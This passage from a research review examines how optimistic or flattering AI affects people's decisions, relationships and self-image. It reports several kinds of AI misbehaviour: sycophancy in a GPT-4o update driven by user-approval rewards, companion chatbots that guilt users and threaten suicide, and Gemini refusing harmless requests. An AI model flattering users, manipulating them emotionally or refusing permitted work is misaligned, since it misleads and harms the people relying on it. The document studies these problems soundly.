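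But the skew score adds a model's estimated chances of success and failure and subtracts 100, so it measures a tendency to give high numbers more than optimism. GPT-5.4-mini put success at about 57% on average and failure at about 56%, which gives a skew of +13. Cho and Koshiyama describe this as inflation of both answers. An overly optimistic model that gave a hopeless bakery an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure would have a skew of 0.

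The midpoint between the stated chance of success and the chance implied by the answer about failure is a better guide. The midpoint is about 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most pessimistic model by the original score. The difference is small, and because the scenarios are invented, nobody can say which model is closer to the truth.

When a benchmark scenario stated the usual success rate, every model repeated it correctly, so a baker who looks up the survival rate of bakeries and includes it in her question should get a sounder estimate. Adding one favourable sentence, for example that a founder had ten years of experience, raised two models' estimates by 13 to 15 points. Experience is a good reason for more confidence, but a chatbot usually can't check whether the user has it.

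*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found a narrower optimism, specific to AI. Models overestimated salaries for AI jobs more than for closely matched jobs outside AI. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by about 10%. Most of the models' lists of recommended investments, studies, careers and startups included AI, usually in first place. Someone deciding whether to retrain could get an overly optimistic picture of AI work from a model that gives realistic advice about other fields.

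*Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) reviews evidence of a spiral, like the one Chandra and colleagues modelled, that leaves founders judging their business ideas too favourably. There is even less evidence about health. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a randomized trial of medical advice with nearly 1,300 people, but it tested whether participants could identify a condition and the right course of action, which would not reveal an overly hopeful prognosis. Researchers do not yet know whether chatbots are generally too optimistic about careers, money or health. To find out, they would have to collect forecasts for many real people and wait for the outcomes.

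### What happens to people who follow the advice

Optimistic advice does little harm if people ignore it, but most people seem to act on what chatbots tell them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues ran a trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, with 2,302 people representative of the British population (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies.

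Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice.

The advice did not make participants happier. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Between 6 and 8% of participants developed more symptoms of anxiety or depression, at similar rates in every group.

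This is reassuring about one conversation with a filtered chatbot, since the researchers' software replaced any response it flagged as harmful. But the researchers did not vary how hopeful the advice was. The chatbot's overall sycophancy did not predict whether people followed its advice. An exploratory analysis linked flattery to following advice, but people eager to change their lives may both receive more praise and act more readily.

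In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted an AI system's moral advice when its justification was poor. In their own trial, at Google DeepMind, 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Repeated use changed how competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, more than personalization did. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments with a single chat, including most of those above.

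*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* is the only one of these studies that measured financial outcomes. In this field experiment in Kenya, researchers gave a random half of 640 small business owners an adviser based on GPT-4. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the owners used it through WhatsApp, and 80% had never used generative AI before.

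On average, the adviser had no clear effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses were already weak did nearly 10% worse with it, while strong performers may have done over 15% better. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose to act on different parts of it. The researchers did not test whether the advice was too optimistic. Still, a plan that an experienced owner would follow selectively may ruin an owner who cannot tell which suggestions are affordable.

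### Pleasant fantasies and effort

Most evidence on hopeful depictions that make no forecast comes from psychology experiments without AI. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen distinguishes expectations, which are beliefs about how likely something is, from fantasies, which are images of it happening. In *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, Kappes and Oettingen (2011) stress that an idealized fantasy may be realistic or unrealistic. It shows the best version of events, usually without setbacks or effort.

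Oettingen and Mayer (2002), in *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, measured both kinds of thinking in four groups of people and later recorded how they fared. The table gives some of the correlations, each adjusted for the other kind of thinking.

| Group | Later outcome | Positive expectations | Positive fantasies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students about to graduate | Job offers within two years | 0.41 | −0.39 |
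| Students with a crush | Relationship with that person | 0.55 | −0.23 |
| Students before an exam | Improvement in grade | 0.21 | −0.16 |
| Hip surgery patients | Movement of the joint | 0.27 | −0.43 |

People who expected to succeed did better, whereas those who enjoyed imagining success did worse. The graduates with more positive fantasies also sent out fewer applications. Some of these links are fragile. Without the adjustment, the correlation between fantasies and romantic success shrinks to −0.10, and Oettingen and Mayer could trace only 40 of the 83 job seekers.

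Kappes and Oettingen then tested whether fantasies cause the lack of effort. In one experiment, 164 female students imagined themselves in beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then pictured the admiration they would receive, and the others considered doubts, such as whether they would get blisters or stumble. Systolic blood pressure, which tends to rise as people prepare for effort, fell by 1.7 points in the first group and barely changed in the second.

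In another experiment, students daydreamed about the coming week. Some had to imagine everything going really well, and others wrote down whatever came to mind. The first group felt less energetic immediately afterwards. A week later, they rated how well they had coped at 5.74 out of 7, compared with 6.57 for the others (*d* ≈ 0.64). Only 40 students completed the experiment, and dropout was higher in the first group.

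The ratings have another possible explanation. The questionnaire asked how disappointed students were and how the week compared with what they had imagined. Students who had just imagined a perfect week would likely be disappointed by the real one, even if they got as much done as usual. In the reference-point formula, the fantasy would have raised the standard *R* without lowering what the students achieved, so this would be harm through comparison. Kappes and Oettingen propose a mechanism closer to substitution, in which the pleasure of imagined success replaces work toward real success. Counting finished essays or job applications would distinguish the two explanations.

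Neither explanation requires a false belief. The baker could know how few bakeries survive and still spend her evenings asking a chatbot to describe her shop. *From Feeling Good to Doing Good* (Oettingen and Gollwitzer, 2019) adds that such fantasies make people happy at the time but predict more depressed feelings later, partly because people get little done.

One proposed remedy is mental contrasting, in which someone imagines a wish coming true and then identifies what stands in the way. *Mental contrasting and energization transfer to low expectancy tasks* (2023) gives the example of a student in a new town who pictures having good company and then admits to being reluctant to approach people. Students who expect to overcome their reluctance try harder, while those who don't can give up the wish and pursue another. Oettingen (2012) considers both outcomes useful.

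*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) combined 24 results from 15,907 people who used mental contrasting along with if-then plans for their obstacles. The combination improved goal attainment by about a third of a standard deviation, though the true effect may be smaller because of publication bias. The effect was larger when people worked with an experimenter (0.47) than with a document (0.28). The effect of working with a chatbot might fall anywhere between the two.

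Researchers have not yet firmly connected this work to AI. None of the trials above gave one group a chatbot's glowing description of their plans and another group a description that included obstacles, then measured how hard each group worked. A fantasy written by a machine may also affect people differently from one they imagine themselves. It could be more vivid and so more satisfying, or it could be easier to dismiss.

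### The case for encouragement

Some AI research suggests that imagining a hopeful future can be good for people. *Future You* (2024) let people talk to a chatbot that played an older version of themselves, which lowered their anxiety and strengthened their sense of connection with their future self. In *Future You* (2025), people felt more hopeful after such a conversation, whether it used text, a voice or an avatar. Those who used text or voice also felt more motivated and energetic, the opposite of what happened to the students who imagined a perfect week. An older self may talk about how it got through difficulties, which would make the conversation more like mental contrasting than a daydream. However, the gains compare people's scores before and after the conversation, and the differences between conditions disappeared once the researchers accounted for starting scores.

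The evidence for building people's confidence is firmer. Oettingen and Mayer describe a programme by Eden and Aviram for people unemployed for more than 18 months. It strengthened their belief that they could search for a job, and they received more job offers than a group that got no help. This kind of confidence is about what a person can do, such as write an application or ask a bank for a loan, so a chatbot can support it without predicting that a user's new bakery will thrive.

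The order of the questions may matter too. In an experiment by Sherman and colleagues, also described by Oettingen and Mayer, people who imagined doing brilliantly at word puzzles solved fewer than people who imagined failing. But among participants who had to state how well they expected to do before they started, those who imagined success did better than those who imagined failure. A chatbot could therefore ask the baker to estimate her chances before it describes the shop, and the description might then help her.

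Harsh advice can do damage as well. Suppose that a successful bakery would be worth $60,000 to her and a failed one would cost her $40,000. If *p* is her chance of success, *G* the gain and *L* the loss, the venture is worth trying when:

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The threshold here is 40%. An adviser who overstates every chance by 15 points will lead people whose real chance is between 25% and 40% to start bakeries when they shouldn't. An adviser who understates every chance by 15 points will stop people whose real chance is between 40% and 55%, who should have gone ahead. The second group is harder to notice because a bakery that never opened leaves no debts or angry reviews. Mental contrasting could make the effect of understating worse, since people who expect to fail let go of their wish when they use it.

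There is little direct evidence on how harsh advice from AI affects people. In the closest experiments, by Cheng and colleagues, disapproval from a chatbot made people more willing to apologize but less willing to consult it again. Correct advice about one quarrel doesn't help people much if they take the next one to a chatbot that agrees with them.

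## Trials and interviews on companionship without friction

When a man who has quarrelled with his sister turns to a friend, he may have to wait until the friend is free. The friend may say that the sister has a point, or may have had a worse day and want to talk about that instead. Researchers call this waiting, disagreement and need to consider the other person "social friction", and a companion app removes most of it.

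### The case for friction

The psychologist Anat Perry wrote *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary on sycophantic AI in the journal Science. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, she argues that friction matters even though it doesn't feel good. Myra Cheng, who led the experiments on flattering advice, told Stanford University (2026) that AI makes friction easy to avoid. She worries that people will become worse at handling uncomfortable situations.

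One version of the argument is that companionship without friction may substitute for contact with other people. The man can find out how the quarrel looked to his sister only by talking to her, and he gets better at apologizing with practice. His sister also loses something if he never calls, because much of what feels like friction to one person is somebody else's need for attention or help.

The other version concerns comparison. A tireless companion raises the man's standard *R* for his friends, as in the reference-point formula, so a distracted reply he once found normal now seems inconsiderate to him.

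Friction has no value in itself, though, since a partner who reads one's messages and forbids one's friendships also creates friction. The argument is most plausible for ordinary, reasonably kind relationships. It predicts that easy agreement from a machine will make people enjoy those relationships less or turn to them less, and researchers can test both predictions.

### Five studies of affirming AI

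In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) describe five preregistered studies with 3,075 American adults. Most compared two versions of GPT-4o, an affirming one that supported the user's views and a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. Both had the same instructions about tone. Cheng's experiments had no such neutral comparison.

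In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how much they would want various kinds of support, either from someone close to them or from an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two chatbots and rated the support they got. The table gives both sets of differences as effect sizes (*d*).

| Type of support | Wanted more from a close person than from AI | Received more from affirming AI than from neutral AI |
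|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information and practical advice | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Affirming AI was therefore better than neutral AI at the things people mainly want from friends and family, and no better at giving information.

The third study tested whether one such conversation changes how people think about the next one with a human. Its 592 participants named a person they would normally ask for advice about a problem, then discussed the problem with a chatbot. Those who talked to the affirming version expected that making this person understand them would take more effort (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger when the person was a friend or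 relative than in the full sample, which included romantic partners.

The fourth study was a three-week trial with 1,364 people, chosen to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Researchers randomly assigned each person to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations, picking from 16 topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All the topics involved decisions that might be unwise, so affirmation had more chance to do harm than in an average week of use.

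Over the three weeks, people who used the affirming chatbot became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. The gap between these inclinations was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral chatbot group, on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.19). They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7, *d* = 0.20), but spent about as much time with other people (*d* = −0.03).

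### What the three-week trial supports

Lower satisfaction with no loss of time together fits harm through comparison. For further evidence, Ibrahim and colleagues compared how well participants felt understood by the people in their lives and by the chatbot. Participants in the neutral group rated people 0.56 points higher than the chatbot, but those in the affirming group rated them only 0.13 points higher. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction, whereas feeling understood by the AI did not account for it on its own. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that satisfaction fell because the AI came so close to making participants feel as understood as the people in their lives did.

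That conclusion may be right, but the analysis is weaker evidence than it looks. The gap depends on how well people feel understood by friends and family as well as by the AI. Someone who feels misunderstood by friends will usually be less satisfied with seeing them, with or without a chatbot, so the gap would predict satisfaction to some extent even if nobody compared the AI with their friends. The researchers also did not assign people to feel more or less understood, so something else could have affected both that feeling and their satisfaction.

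The satisfaction result needs to be replicated. Ibrahim and colleagues announced the measure in advance, but only as an exploratory one outside their four main outcomes. Of those four, only the preference for asking AI or people changed clearly. The affirming chatbot had no significant effect on how understood participants felt by others, on their intellectual humility, or on whether they rated themselves above average. The satisfaction question appeared only in the surveys between the first and the last, which the group without a chatbot did not take. The trial therefore cannot show whether affirming AI made people less satisfied than no AI would have, or whether neutral AI made them more satisfied.

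A less likely explanation seems to be that the chatbot persuaded people that their friends were in the wrong, and that they enjoyed their friends less as a result. In an additional study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the affirming chatbot did not make them blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. People in the trial also felt no more certain of their views with the affirming chatbot than with the neutral one.

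The evidence on substitution is mixed. Time with others stayed the same, which counts against withdrawal, at least within three weeks. But a man can have dinner with a friend as often as before and stop mentioning his sister because he has already talked about her enough with the app. Asking about hours would not detect this change. The third study suggests this could happen, although it measured what people expected, not what they later told anyone.

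In the fifth study, 500 people exchanged three messages with each of three unlabelled chatbots and chose which to continue with. The affirming chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. However, the style people prefer after three messages may not be the one they prefer after a month.

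### What people with AI partners describe

Average changes of a fifth of a point could hide much larger changes for a few people, which interviews can reveal. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI when they were between 18 and 25. Most also shared excerpts from their chats.

Several participants said that the AI had raised their expectations of human partners. One man wanted a partner who was "a little more obedient", though he knew this was unrealistic. Another compared people with the chatbot Grok, which he considered a perfect model, and said that he now noticed their faults immediately. While both men's accounts describe comparison, a young woman's account is closer to harm through belief. Her companion played a multimillionaire, and she had come to think that such men might be easy to find,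 though she later corrected this belief.

In other cases the AI seemed to take a partner's place. One woman said that talking to her companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. Another felt she had already experienced an ideal relationship. She no longer looked to a husband for love, so she expected less of one and felt she could accept a loveless marriage if her family arranged it.

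But some of these people had expected too little. One woman's former boyfriend never listened to her. After using a companion that did, she decided to look for a man who would. A man whose girlfriend had disliked him talking to anyone else was confused at first when his companion encouraged him to have a life of his own. If someone's standard *R* is so low that they put up with mistreatment, raising it will rightly make them less satisfied. Whether a drop in satisfaction like the one Ibrahim and colleagues measured is a harm therefore depends on whether the friends and partners deserved the lower rating.

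Participants also described learning from their companions. One woman called hers "a trial run" and said its pep talks helped her approach people and make friends when she started college. Another woman had become calmer when relatives lashed out at her, but she found it harder to comfort other people, which she blamed on getting so much validation without having to give any.

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, heard similarly divided accounts from 30 people, nearly all women, recruited on the Chinese social platform rednote. Eight of them said relying on AI had reduced their wish to spend time with friends and family. One married woman called her AI her soulmate and her husband "the daily necessity". Another participant said her relationship with her human partner had improved once the AI relieved some of her stress.

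To explain the differences, Pang and colleagues propose that AI amplifies whatever state a user is already in. Someone who is recovering recovers faster, and someone who avoids people avoids them more. This is hard to test with interviews. One participant came to her companion heartbroken and in despair and became confident and cheerful, which looks like the reverse of amplification, but Pang and colleagues attribute her recovery to strengths she already had. Unless researchers measure people's state before they start using the AI, they can explain any outcome as the amplification of some existing strength or weakness.

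These accounts show that such changes can happen, but not how common they are. Pang and colleagues required an ongoing relationship and at least ten posts or comments about it, which excluded people who tried a companion for a week and lost interest. Chen and Hiniker included people whose relationships had ended, but they too recruited through online communities and public posts. All participants had to be willing to discuss an intimate and often embarrassing subject with a stranger. They were also relying on memory, and a person who says that AI made them pickier cannot know how picky they would have become without it.

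### Companions that create friction of their own

Real companion apps are less smooth than the ideal. For *Fast-food Intimacy*, Lai and Cheon (2026) interviewed 16 users, mostly women, of an AI boyfriend on the Chinese app Soul. It said it loved them and used pet names within an exchange or two, which many of the women found inauthentic. It forgot what they had told it, and content rules made some subjects risky to raise. The women had to remind it of earlier conversations, rephrase their messages and lower their expectations.

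*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 interviews and 43 survey responses with 41,867 Reddit posts and comments. People with AI partners found changes to the underlying model more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public. Some moved their companion to another company's system to preserve its personality.

Some companions also make emotional demands. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a second paper by Chen and Hiniker, again draws on interviews and chat excerpts from 16 young adults. It describes companions that coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and provoked arguments. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. In the interviews by Pang and colleagues, a user told his companion about an outing with friends, and it said it hoped he wouldn't forget it, which made him feel guilty.

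Demands like these bring the burdens of friction without its main benefits. The man may give up an evening with friends to comfort a jealous chatbot, and nobody feels better, whereas comforting his sister helps her, and she may do the same for him next month. Making companions more demanding is therefore not a remedy in itself. Disagreement is useful if it tells him something about the quarrel, and another person's needs matter because someone actually feels them.

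### Trials on loneliness and dependence

Randomized trials can separate the effects of a companion from the circumstances that led someone to it, at least over a few weeks, but interviews cannot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes an early large trial run jointly by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) reports a British trial twice as large. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026), researchers took AI away from people who already used it. The table compares these trials with the three-week trial of affirming AI.

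| What the researchers varied | People | Length | Main social result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text or voice, and the topic of conversation | 981 | Four weeks | Heavier users were lonelier and saw people less, but nobody assigned them to heavy use |
| How much the chatbot sought a relationship | 2,028 | Four weeks | No difference in loneliness and social connection |
| Whether the chatbot affirmed the user | 1,364 | Three weeks | Less satisfaction with social interactions, same time with others |
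| Two weeks or one day without AI | 625 | Two weeks | Less loneliness and more contact in person without AI |

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. By the end, they were slightly less lonely on average and socialized slightly less. Neither change is strong evidence of chatbots' effects, because every participant used one and the season or holidays could have caused both changes. At equal levels of use, people who spoke to ChatGPT were a little less lonely than those who typed, but this advantage faded among heavier users.

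In that trial's best-known result, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The analysis adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start. But people chose how long to talk, and someone whose friend moved away in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of it.

Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning participants different intensities of the experience. They found a pattern in the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.1 that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and added or subtracted it at different strengths to make five versions of the model. The warmest joked, claimed feelings and talked about itself, while the coldest was formal and distant. Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday.

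In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, this lead had shrunk to 4 points, but attachment had not shrunk. Over the month, people with the relationship-seeking versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and afterwards they were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern also found in addiction. About 23% of all participants showed this pattern. Giving people a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one led to about one more person showing it for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters.

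The trial detected neither benefit nor harm to people's social lives from this attachment. The relationship-seeking versions changed a combined score for loneliness and social connection by 0.04 standard deviations, give or take about 0.06. Their effect on a score for anxiety, depression and general well-being was 0.00.

This seems to conflict with the lower satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found, possibly because the two trials varied different things. Kirk and colleagues changed how personal the chatbot was, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues kept the tone constant and changed whether it agreed with the user. In Cheng's experiments, too, a warm style mattered much less than taking the user's side. Agreement may therefore affect relationships more than warmth does. However, the trials also measured different outcomes, and a person can enjoy conversations with friends a little less without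 becoming lonelier.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues tested substitution most directly. They recruited Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and installed a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services. One group went without AI for two weeks, and the other for one day.

The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw people in person more often (0.18) and felt more social support (0.10). The difference between the groups in how many people they dealt with each day widened over the two weeks. Both groups worked about the same number of hours. The two-week group's mood and general well-being did not change detectably.

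About 8% of respondents who described their social lives in the final survey mentioned asking people for things they would otherwise have asked AI for, such as recipes from relatives or ideas from colleagues. Others said they had spent less time on their devices or been more present in conversations.

The effects are small enough for flaws in the trial to matter. About 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group, so the people who remained in each group may have differed. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for this. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who lasted two weeks earned an $80 bonus. Because they had given something up, they may have made more effort to see friends or looked harder for an improvement.

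Two weeks after the trial, the people who had gone without AI for longer were still less lonely (0.16). They said they were using AI less, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no clear difference between the groups. If the benefit is real, part of it may have come from habits that people renewed during the trial, such as calling a sister for a recipe, and kept once they could use ChatGPT again.

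This is good evidence that AI can displace human contact, but not that idealized replies are the cause. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. A blunt answer about how long to roast a chicken can replace a call to one's mother as easily as a flattering one, so a developer could remove all sycophancy from an assistant without reducing this kind of substitution. The trial also excluded people unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, probably including many who are in love with a chatbot.

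The longest study of companion app users is observational. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people in person had lower well-being. For intensity of use, the coefficients for these two links are about −0.17 and 0.14. Multiplying them suggests that a user one standard deviation above average in intensity would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through less time with people in person.

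That difference is very small, and the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same second survey, so unhappy people may have avoided company and turned to chatbots instead. How involved people had been a year earlier did not directly predict their later well-being. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and they may have been the ones who benefited least or most.

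### Lonely users

Whether a companion helps a lonely person depends on the alternative. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or journaling, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Feeling heard seemed to explain the relief. In a longer study in the review, though, texting daily with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting daily with a randomly chosen human peer. Participants had briefly met their peers in person beforehand, which may have given the peers an advantage.

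Lonely people could fare better or worse than others with AI companions. Someone with no friends to call gives up little human contact by talking to an app and has the most relief to gain, but that relief could also remove their reason to go out and meet people. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarizes research showing that companions can ease isolated people's loneliness in the moment, but that heavy and emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and deepen loneliness, particularly among those who lack strong support from others.

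The large trials don't settle the matter. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether affirming AI had stronger effects on people with weaker social networks and found no sign that it did, but their cross-section of Americans may have included few truly isolated people. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who were lonely at the start were usually still lonely four weeks later. This shows that loneliness tends to last, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made loneliness last longer.

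The interviews suggest that loneliness often precedes companion use. One young man Chen and Hiniker interviewed went back to his companions after about a year because he was lonely, and thought he would need them less if he had a more active social life. A woman who started using a companion after a breakup deleted the app two months later, when she was spending more time with her friends. He would appear in a survey as a lonely user and she might not appear at all, so companions would look worse for people than they are.

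In a better test, researchers would recruit isolated people and randomly assign them to a companion app, regular conversations with another person, or a waiting list. They would follow participants for at least six months, counting the friends they made and asking how lonely they felt. If the app group felt less lonely than the waiting-list group but made fewer friends, that would be evidence that the app does harm by substituting for friendship.

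## How developers can set defaults for appearance and tone

Labels on idealized images have rarely kept people from feeling less satisfied with their bodies, and telling people that advice came from an AI did not stop flattery from affecting them. Developers can instead change what their systems produce when users don't specify appearance or tone. Several companies have made such changes, and two had to reverse one within days or weeks.

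### Where a default comes from

A generator's usual woman, like a chatbot's usual reaction to big news, results from decisions at several stages. Developers can change:

- the training data, for example by keeping the plain and old faces that a quality filter would remove;
- the instructions to raters, for example by asking about fidelity rather than personal taste;
- the reward model, for example by correcting its scores for attractiveness;
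- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation;
- a product setting, such as a slider or an on-off switch.

The first three affect what the model learns, but they require new training. A developer can change a system prompt or a setting in minutes, but this only selects among things the model can already do. For example, a setting for ordinary faces doesn't help if the generator draws them badly.

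The best stage of training to change depends on what causes the default. Guo and colleagues argue that skewed demographics come mainly from the original training data, while the preference for pretty pictures comes from human ratings that developers add on purpose. If so, a developer would correct the ages of the women at the beach by changing the data, and the flattering evening light by changing the ratings. But the causes overlap, because training on ratings also made faces younger and more often female in tests by Mannering and colleagues.

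Rewording the instructions to raters may achieve little by itself. In one of Mannering and colleagues' simulated contests, attractive AI-generated faces led photographs of plainer people by 131 rating points when participants ranked pictures by aesthetic preference, and by 117 when they ranked them by fidelity. Participants who spent longer on the survey tended to favour attractive faces less, but that could have been chance.

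Developers can also set a default by rewriting users' requests. According to OpenAI's developer guide *What's new with DALL·E 3?* (2023), the language model GPT-4 expanded every request before the image generator DALL-E 3 received it, and software developers using the model could not turn this off. A one-line request for a grid of cubes became a paragraph about careful painting and consistent light. If a user asked for a woman without describing her, the same step could give her grey hair and a thick waist, or make her "radiant".

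### Style settings in image generators

DALL-E 3 had a "vivid" style, which leaned toward dramatic, hyper-real images, and a "natural" style, which produced plainer ones. Vivid was the default for developers, and ChatGPT used it for every picture. But the guide recommends natural for stock photographs and for matching real objects, because DALL-E 3 could exaggerate subjects that were meant to be simple. These seem to include an ordinary woman at the beach.

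OpenAI's style setting is no longer available. The company supported it only for DALL-E 3, which it has since shut down, according to its page on the model.

Midjourney, another image generator, has a slider that runs from 0 to 1000, with a default of 100, according to Midjourney's *Stylize*. Low values follow the request closely, while high values produce more artistic pictures that may stray from it. An older version of the page adds that Midjourney trained its system to favour artistic colour, composition and forms, and that the slider controls how strongly this training applies. Users can also switch to a mode called Raw, which gives more realistic, photo-like results with simple requests, according to Midjourney's *Raw*. An earlier page, Midjourney's *Style*, describes such images as having "less automatic beautification". Users can save either setting as their own default.

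These documents describe drama, colour and composition, but don't mention age, weight or skin. Midjourney's examples of reduced beautification include an ice cream icon and a child's drawing of a cat. A plainer style might therefore make the lighting duller without changing how young or attractive people look. An auditor could check by sending Midjourney the same requests at settings of 0, 100 and 1000, with and without Raw, and rating the attractiveness of the people in the pictures. If attractiveness rose with the setting, Midjourney could make people look more ordinary by default just by lowering the default setting.

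### Retouching on phones and social media

Starting with the Pixel 4a in 2020, Google's phones have come with face retouching turned off by default, as the company announced in *More controls and transparency for your selfies*. Users can turn it on.

Google gave two reasons, based on its studies in four countries and conversations with child and mental health experts. First, people may not know that a filter is on, and may be distressed when they later see their unretouched face. Second, automatic retouching suggests to people that their appearance needs adjusting. A clear on-screen indicator would solve only the first problem, which depends on a false belief. Someone who knows that her phone has slimmed her face may still wonder whether her face needed slimming.

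Google's *Finding Wellbeing in Filters and Selfies* (2020) also advises designers to avoid names such as "beautification" and "slimming", show when retouching is on, and let people compare versions of a photograph side by side. Google called its own feature "face retouching" and replaced the sparkles in its icon with a pen. The published evidence is thin. Google reports that 80% of parents worried about filters and that two-thirds of teenagers said peers had bullied them over how they looked in selfies, but neither figure shows that filters cause harm.

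TikTok chose a stricter measure in November 2024, when it announced that it would stop people under 18 from using some effects that alter their appearance (Grahn, 2024, *Updates from our European Safety Forum*). It also planned to tell users more about how an effect might change their looks and to give new guidance to people who design effects. TikTok had commissioned research from the British charity Internet Matters, in which teenagers and parents distinguished between obviously funny effects, such as animal ears, and those that change how a person looks. They worried, among other things, that viewers might not notice the appearance-changing effects.

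This distinction fits the survey evidence linking beautifying filters, but not silly ones, to body dissatisfaction. But an age limit only works if the platform knows how old its users are. TikTok says it removes around 6 million accounts a month that it believes belong to children under 13, so many children evidently give a false age.

### A default that overcorrected

In February 2024, soon after its Gemini app began generating images of people, Google had to withdraw a default meant to make the images more representative. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that the app produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused to show white people. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the results were "completely unacceptable", according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024).

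In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation of what went wrong with Gemini's images of people. Users who ask for football players or someone walking a dog may well want to see a range of people, so Google had tuned the system to provide one. But the tuning did not account for requests that clearly should not produce a range. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google stopped generating images of people about three weeks after launch.

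The mistake was to apply a default to something the request had already settled. "A German soldier in 1943" says nothing about race, but the date and the army make some answers far more likely than others. If *x* stands for a person's features and *c* for everything that a request states or implies, a generator that matches reality should draw from:

*P*(*x* | *c*)

The default can be the range of features among people who fit the request. Gemini's outputs sometimes didn't reflect the context of the request, and the same mistake is possible with bodies. For example, an unfit eighty-year-old on the podium of an Olympic sprint doesn't fit the context. Showing only lean young women at a public swimming pool is the opposite mistake, because it adds a restriction that the user never gave.

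### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented change to a default tone happened by accident, in an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

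A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose that the main signal gives a sober reply 1 point and a flattering reply 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 1. If the thumbs signal has weight *v* and the main signal has weight 1 − *v*, the totals are:

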